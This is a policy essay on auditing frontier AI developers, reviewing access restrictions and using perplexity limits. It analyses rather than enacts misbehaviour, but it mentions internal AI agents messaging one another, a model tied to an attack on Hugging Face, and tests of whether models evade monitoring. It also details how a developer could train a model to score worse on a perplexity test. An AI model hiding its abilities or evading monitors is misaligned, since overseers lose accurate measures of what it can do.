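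The evaluators' independence also varies. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and approves which of its staff can take part. Goodfire looks more like a contractor, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of what evaluators examine.

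Under its terms with OpenAI, Transluce will give the Safety and Security Committee its complete, unredacted findings and can take concerns to the committee directly. This could fix a weakness in OpenAI's governance, because the committee will have a source of information that doesn't depend on managers. The public will learn less, because Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The main model involved in the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased internal one. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, it could tell the committee but not Hugging Face's customers.

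| What the evaluator sees | Case in 2026 | Who paid | Who chose the questions | OpenAI's power over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Summer safety index | The institute that publishes it | The institute | Decides what to disclose in the first place |
| A finished model | GPT-5.6 Sol | No fee, under METR's usual policy | METR, using its own tasks | Had to approve the post |
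| Selected internal records | Hugging Face investigation | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models | Both sides, from METR's list plus one from OpenAI | Could redact non-public information |
| Limited access on site | Transluce's six-week pilot | No fee, but OpenAI pays for computing | Both sides agreed the scope | Can request redactions, and no results on internal-only models |
| Continuing access like an employee's | None yet at OpenAI | | | |

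### Proposals for better audits

Researchers had published more demanding designs before OpenAI announced its four agreements. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear routes for escalating concerns. It also recommends that evaluators cover how a developer monitors its own AI agents, what the agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. Continuous assessment matters because problems can arise when no evaluator is present. OpenAI's agents began exchanging messages on 12 May 2026, so a six-week assessment that ended on 11 May would have missed all of the messages.

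Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. Testing specific claims is easier to judge than a general request to look for problems, but the developer could avoid making claims about its weakest points. METR's October proposal reduces that risk by having researchers search broadly for misbehaviour, using the company's code and infrastructure much as an employee could. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR was narrower than that proposal.

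OpenAI has also supported two California bills on auditing, which Lehane (2026) describes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. SB 813 would create a way to designate qualified independent assessors, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence. Both had passed the legislature by 9 September and were on their way to Governor Newsom. OpenAI would prefer the federal government to set the rules for assessments. Shared rules, whether state or federal, could help evaluators who now have to negotiate access separately with a company that can refuse.

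### What nobody has measured about restrictions

All these proposals are about whether AI is safe, so an evaluator could follow any of them perfectly and still not know whether a company had restricted its models too much. METR published its results on GPT-5.6 Sol on the day OpenAI limited the model to about 20 customers. METR had measured what Sol could do, but someone would need to know more than that to judge whether that was the right number. None of OpenAI's four new evaluators has the job of finding out whether a restriction was needed, whom it harmed or whether the company chose its approved users fairly.

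To judge whether a restriction is needed, an evaluator would have to compare the restricted model with what people could already use. Anthropic made a small comparison of this kind in June. It gave eight other models the task that had alarmed officials about Fable 5, and all eight could do it. An independent evaluator could repeat the test with more tasks and compare how people of different skill levels perform with and without the model.

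The evaluator would also need a dated record of the decision, including the test results, the milder options that managers considered and how long they expected the restriction to last. Otherwise it would be too easy to judge the managers with hindsight. If no attack happens, nobody can be sure that the restriction prevented one, even with a complete record. It is therefore easier to judge whether the decision was reasonable than whether it worked.

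The harm from excluding users is easier to measure if the developer plans to measure it. Suppose 400 hospitals meet the requirements for a security model and the developer can support only 200. If it chose them by lottery, an evaluator could compare how quickly the two groups repaired serious flaws. If hospitals with the model took 10 days on average and the others took 25, exclusion would have left flaws open for an extra 15 days on average. The comparison would understate the model's total benefit, because some repairs to shared software would help both groups. A lottery would be a poor choice if some hospitals faced much greater danger than others.

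Without a lottery, the evaluator could use records of what customers did before and after they lost access. Some might have switched to another model within a day, while others might have abandoned a project. The developer could supply these records as totals for each type of customer, so nobody would have to read private conversations.

The most useful record for judging fairness would be a log of applications. It would give each applicant's size, sector and country, the criteria in force at the time, the decision and the reason for it, how long the decision took, and any commercial ties between the applicant and the developer. Suppose 300 large companies and 100 clinics met the published criteria, and the developer approved 90% of the companies but only 40% of the clinics. The developer would have to explain the difference, and it might have a good reason, such as a shortage of staff to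 help clinics install the model safely.

The log would miss people who never applied because they hadn't heard of the programme or assumed they would be turned down, but an evaluator could survey them separately. The log would also have to record which names government officials had asked the company to add or remove, since OpenAI and Anthropic no longer control their lists alone. An evaluator inside the company might be able to read those requests, but would probably need the government's permission to publish them.

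## How can a decision to trade empowerment for control be reviewed?

An outside evaluator can judge a restriction only if the people who imposed it said what they were doing and why. A developer or government could make that possible by following eight steps:

1. State in advance what will trigger a restriction.
2. Publish the evidence for it, with a secret annex for details that would help an attacker.
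3. Record which less restrictive options it considered and why they weren't enough.
4. Define the models, users and uses that the restriction covers.
5. Set a date when the restriction ends.
6. Have somebody other than the proposer decide.
7. Let excluded users appeal.
8. Report afterwards on the effects.

### Precedents for the eight steps

A government can publish the threshold that triggers a rule without revealing how it tests for danger, as the United States does in its export controls. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that these rules have listed encryption key lengths and hardware performance figures for decades. Companies could work out their obligations while officials kept their assessment methods classified. But companies also design products to fall just below published thresholds. After the United States restricted exports of fast AI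 chips to China in 2022, Nvidia sold Chinese customers a version with slower connections between chips, and officials had to tighten the rule a year later.

Anthropic and METR tried something close to a secret annex in November 2026. Anthropic let METR study its internal data and interview its staff, and METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's many redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR saying that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. The public therefore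 has to trust METR on the most important points. This is better than having to trust Anthropic, but letting the reviewer choose what to redact would be better still.

Courts in Canada and much of Europe consider less restrictive options as part of a test called proportionality. A judge asks whether a restriction has a legitimate aim, whether it helps achieve that aim, whether a milder measure would work, and whether the benefit justifies the harm. In 2009 the British Treasury barred financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because of Iran's nuclear programme. The UK Supreme Court struck down the order in 2013, partly because the Treasury had no good reason to single out one bank when others posed the same risk. Anthropic could have made the same argument about Fable 5, since eight other models could do what had alarmed officials. But Bank Mellat waited more than three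 years for the ruling, and judges often defer to ministers on national security.

American drug regulators may let only certified doctors and pharmacies handle an especially dangerous medicine, and the rules for each drug specify who may prescribe it and what checks patients need. Some manufacturers cited these safety rules when they refused to sell samples to companies that wanted to make cheaper generic versions. Congress passed a law against this in 2019. An AI developer could abuse a vetting programme in the same way, by rejecting a competitor and calling it a safety decision.

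An expiry date does little if the person who wants the power can extend it. A US president's declaration of a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since.

Approval by a separate body can also become a formality. American intelligence agencies need a special court's approval for much of their surveillance inside the country. Its judges usually hear only the government's side. From 1979 to 2012, they rejected 11 of more than 33,000 applications, though they made the government change some others.

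The American no-fly list shows how secrecy can undermine appeals. For years officials wouldn't tell travellers whether they were on it, so people had to rebut accusations they hadn't seen. A federal judge ruled in 2014 that this was unconstitutional. Officials now tell American citizens and permanent residents whether they are on the list, but can still withhold the reasons. With an AI access list, the harm comes from being left off, but an excluded clinic has the same difficulty appealing if it doesn't know the criteria.

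One precedent for the final report comes from Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, a lawyer who can read secret material and publishes regular reports on how the government uses its powers. Ministers can ignore the recommendations, and sometimes do. OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2 is closer in subject, but OpenAI wrote it about its own decision.

### De Mooy's questions for the secret framework

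De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, published her five questions on 5 August 2026, a day after officials showed industry the framework that they have kept secret. She accepts that the government should review powerful models before release. Her test is whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer these questions:

1. What makes a model subject to review? She wants officials to publish the kinds of capability that count and the standard of evidence, so that a developer can predict the answer before it finishes training.
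2. How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? She wants a maximum period. After that the developer could release the model, unless the government invoked a specific legal power and explained why.
3. Who decides who gets access, and by what criteria? About 100 organisations had access when she wrote, and officials had published no criteria.
4. What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong? It should get written reasons, with narrow redactions, and an appeal to another government authority.
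5. What will officials tell the public, and when? She wants yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long they took and what they decided, as well as prompt notice of any restriction.

She also wants to penalise failures to report. Officials who didn't report would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and if they kept failing to report, the programme would lapse unless legislators renewed it.

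Her first question was still unanswered in October, when Conner asked which models the framework covers.

Nobody has tried De Mooy's standards on AI, so she supports them with precedents. The precedents are good for published thresholds but weaker for appeals. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of government agencies, and an exporter's appeal normally goes to a senior official in the same department, although De Mooy names export control as a field with proper appeal rights. She also gives the right of appeal only to developers, so a clinic that officials left off the list could read the criteria but would have nowhere to argue that it met them.

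She thinks a trigger based on computing power is useful only as a first screen, because developers can stay just under the limit or, at little cost, make a model more capable after the main training run. Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 models below California's threshold supports her view.

### Three tiers of access

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, try to answer the question about criteria for every model at once. They argue that access should narrow as a system becomes more capable, more autonomous and more harmful if something goes wrong, and propose three tiers:

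- AI for Learning covers deliberately limited models for students and the general public. Anyone could use them anonymously, and developers could publish the weights.
- AI for Exploration covers stronger models for researchers, software developers and businesses. As capability rose, users would have to register, prove their identity and accept monitoring.
- Full-Scale Frontier AI covers models at or near the frontier. Only vetted organisations could use them, for approved purposes and with full records, and the weights would stay private.

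An independent body would rate each system on four scales: its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its declared purpose and safety record. The system's highest rating would determine its tier. For example, a tutoring system rated 1 for capability and field but 3 for autonomy would go in the top tier.

Toh and Jain's best evidence is about open weights. They cite researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. This is a good reason not to publish the most dangerous weights, but it doesn't show that three tiers would reduce misuse, or what people in the lower tiers would lose. Toh and Jain call their curves of access against capability "illustrative, not measured".

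They admit that restricting frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands, and hope that a broad middle tier will limit this. Their highest-result rule makes that less likely, because one high score moves a system into a higher tier and nothing can move it back down. As ordinary business software becomes more autonomous, more of it will end up in the top tier unless the independent body keeps revising its criteria. An expiry date for each decision would force the body to review it.

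### Perplexity as a trigger

OpenAI has proposed a more exact trigger, for limits on development. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads part of a document and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Suppose it gave the next two tokens in the real document probabilities of 50% and 25%. Its log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms:

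(−ln 0.5 − ln 0.25) / 2 = (0.69 + 1.39) / 2 = 1.04

The perplexity is e<sup>1.04</sup>, or about 2.8. On average, the model's uncertainty was the same as in a guess among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave both tokens 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same as a coin toss for each token.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives its models' scores on a sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. When OpenAI upgraded to a model that scored about 0.76, it began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Jakub Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that its models gave the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% at 0.76, and would be about 50% at 0.68 to 0.7.

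Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set a first limit or a date.

Developers may not have long to choose one. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

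The measure has a serious gap, because it covers only pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which can add a lot of ability without changing the score. OpenAI lists this among the weaknesses of its own idea, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes it his main objection. Anthropic scored OpenAI's older models on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. IT之家 reports the comparison:

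| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. It could also push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan would instead use a capability score for the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, with auditors inside the companies to check all three. OpenAI would also use other evaluations alongside perplexity, so the two companies disagree less than some headlines suggest.

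Outsiders could check a perplexity score, but only with a developer's help. Microsoft showed that comparison is possible by reporting a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's own test set, using the same tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Microsoft's AI chief, who called this access a special case and suggested measuring per byte of text rather than per token, since other developers split text differently. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an independent group could fairly easily build a test set for all developers.

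Cheating would be harder to rule out, because a limit like this would make companies want to look worse on the test, when they usually want to look good. Larsen and his co-authors give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. If it gives zero probability to a token that does appear, its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is. A subtler method could also work. Suppose a model's true score is 0.68, and its developer trains it to give a probability of one in a million to one token in every hundred, choosing tokens it could otherwise predict almost perfectly. Each of those tokens adds about 13.8 to the total, so the average rises by 0.14 and the model scores 0.82, which is worse than the model that did the mathematics.

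Auditors might catch this by reading the training code and data, or by training the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. OpenAI's current evaluators don't have such broad access. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit if a reasonable third party judges it, but note that Pachocki doesn't name one. They also warn that developers would keep discovering better training methods while waiting, so capabilities could jump when the limit rose or if one company broke it.

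Even a reliable perplexity score wouldn't justify restricting a particular group of users. Perplexity measures a model's general ability, so it can't show that the model is good at hacking, or that a bank should have access to it and a clinic shouldn't.

### Asking the public

The public could help write triggers and access rules. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have consulted people about how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's ideas. The group resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and region. About half the ideas in the resulting document matched those in Anthropic's own rules.

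Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's version of the rules. The model was less biased than one trained on the company's version, and about as good at language and mathematics. Anthropic didn't adopt the public's version for its products, but it later used one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, for its Claude 3 models.

OpenAI started the same year by giving ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of gathering public views. In its 2025 worldwide survey, participants compared possible answers from a model. OpenAI rewrote some, but not all, of the Model Spec passages that conflicted with participants' preferences.

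Neither company had to follow any of these results. The results also concerned what a model should say to people who already had access to it. OpenAI and Anthropic could ask a similar group who should get access first when a model is scarce or dangerous.

Ireland has given public deliberation more influence. In 2017 a citizens' assembly issued a non-binding recommendation to loosen the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and voters removed the ban in a binding referendum the following year. A developer can't hold a referendum, but it could promise in advance to follow a panel's ranking of, say, hospitals, water companies and open-source maintainers, unless it published a safety reason for not doing so. The panel would have to rank them before a crisis, because it couldn't meet quickly enough to deal with a new jailbreak.

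### The GPT-5.6 release, step by step

The limited launch of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 is a useful case for the eight steps because OpenAI explained its part fairly openly.

| Step | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger stated in advance | Unmet | Officials reportedly worried about "Mythos-like" abilities, which nobody had defined |
| Published evidence | Unmet | OpenAI published test results, but the government published no reasons |
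| Less restrictive options | Unknown | There is no public record of what officials considered |
| Defined scope | Unmet | The public knew the model and the rough number of customers, but not who qualified or why |
| Expiry date | Unmet | The limits ended after 13 days, but nobody had set a binding date |
| Separate decider | Unknown | Altman said the government approved customers, and a White House official denied it |
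| Appeal for excluded users | Unmet | Neither OpenAI nor the government announced one |
| Later report on effects | Unmet | No public report had appeared by early December |

The table measures whether anyone could review the decision, not whether it was right. A 13-day delay may have done little harm, and officials may have had good evidence. OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 would do better on published evidence and later reporting, but it would also fail the tests for a separate decider and an appeal.

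Some of the missing steps would have taken almost no effort. On the first day, the government could have announced an end date and published a one-page explanation without revealing anything about its tests.

### Terms for OpenAI's April clause

Altman's April sentence about trading empowerment for resilience could have come with terms like these:

> OpenAI will restrict access for resilience only when a model crosses a risk threshold that OpenAI has already published. In an emergency that no threshold covers, it may restrict access for up to 14 days. On the first day it will publish its evidence, the milder options it rejected, an end date, and the models, users and uses affected. An independent reviewer will approve any secret annex. No restriction will last more than 14 days without the reviewer's approval, or more than 60 days without a renewal based on new evidence. Anyone OpenAI excludes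 can appeal to the reviewer, who will answer with reasons within 14 days. The reviewer will publish a report on the restriction's effects within 90 days of its end. These terms also apply when a government asks for a restriction without a binding order.

The last sentence is there because of GPT-5.6. OpenAI called its arrangement with officials voluntary, so it could have told them that it had already promised to publish certain things. The terms would have changed little else in that case, because the restriction ended a day before it would have needed the reviewer's approval. They would matter much more for a restriction like Project Glasswing, which kept Mythos Preview from the public for months. They wouldn't have helped Fable 5's users, because Anthropic had received a binding order.

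OpenAI could make these terms more binding than a blog post would by adding them to the framework that California's SB 53 requires it to follow, or by agreeing with the state's attorney general to add them to their memorandum.

### Would review be too slow, too open or too easy to capture?

A developer that has just found a dangerous ability in its model can't wait for a hearing. Under the terms above, it could restrict the model immediately and justify the decision within two weeks. Similarly, an American federal judge can issue a temporary order in an emergency without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires within 14 days.

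Appeals would be harder to handle quickly. If 2,000 excluded users appealed and each case took half an hour, a reviewer would need about 13 full-time staff to finish in two weeks. A company that already vets thousands of security specialists could afford this, and the reviewer could decide similar cases together.

Secrecy is a stronger objection, because officials have good reason to hide their exact hacking tests. But De Mooy argues that classification should protect specific technical findings, not the existence, length or outcome of a review. The Bank Mellat case is also a reason to be sceptical when a government insists that secret material is essential. The UK Supreme Court held a closed session to consider a secret judgment from a lower court, and found nothing in it that affected the result. Still, every extra reader makes a leak more likely, so the annex should be short and few people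 should see it.

The hardest problem is that either the developer or the government could capture the reviewer. A developer might choose a reviewer who approves whatever it wants, while officials might put pressure on one who objects to their list. The accord that six companies signed with the White House in September 2026 offers little protection. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments, and Reuters reports that each company will hire its own auditor.

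A reviewer would be more independent if someone outside the company appointed them for a fixed term and the company paid a set fee that it couldn't withhold. California's attorney general could choose from candidates nominated by hospitals, universities and small software firms, though he has his own political interests. Publishing the decisions would at least make it easier to notice if the reviewer began to favor the company. Approving 40 restrictions out of 40 wouldn't prove bias by itself, since all 40 might have been justified, but excluded users could compare the reasons with their own applications, and a journalist could ask why every close case had gone the same way.
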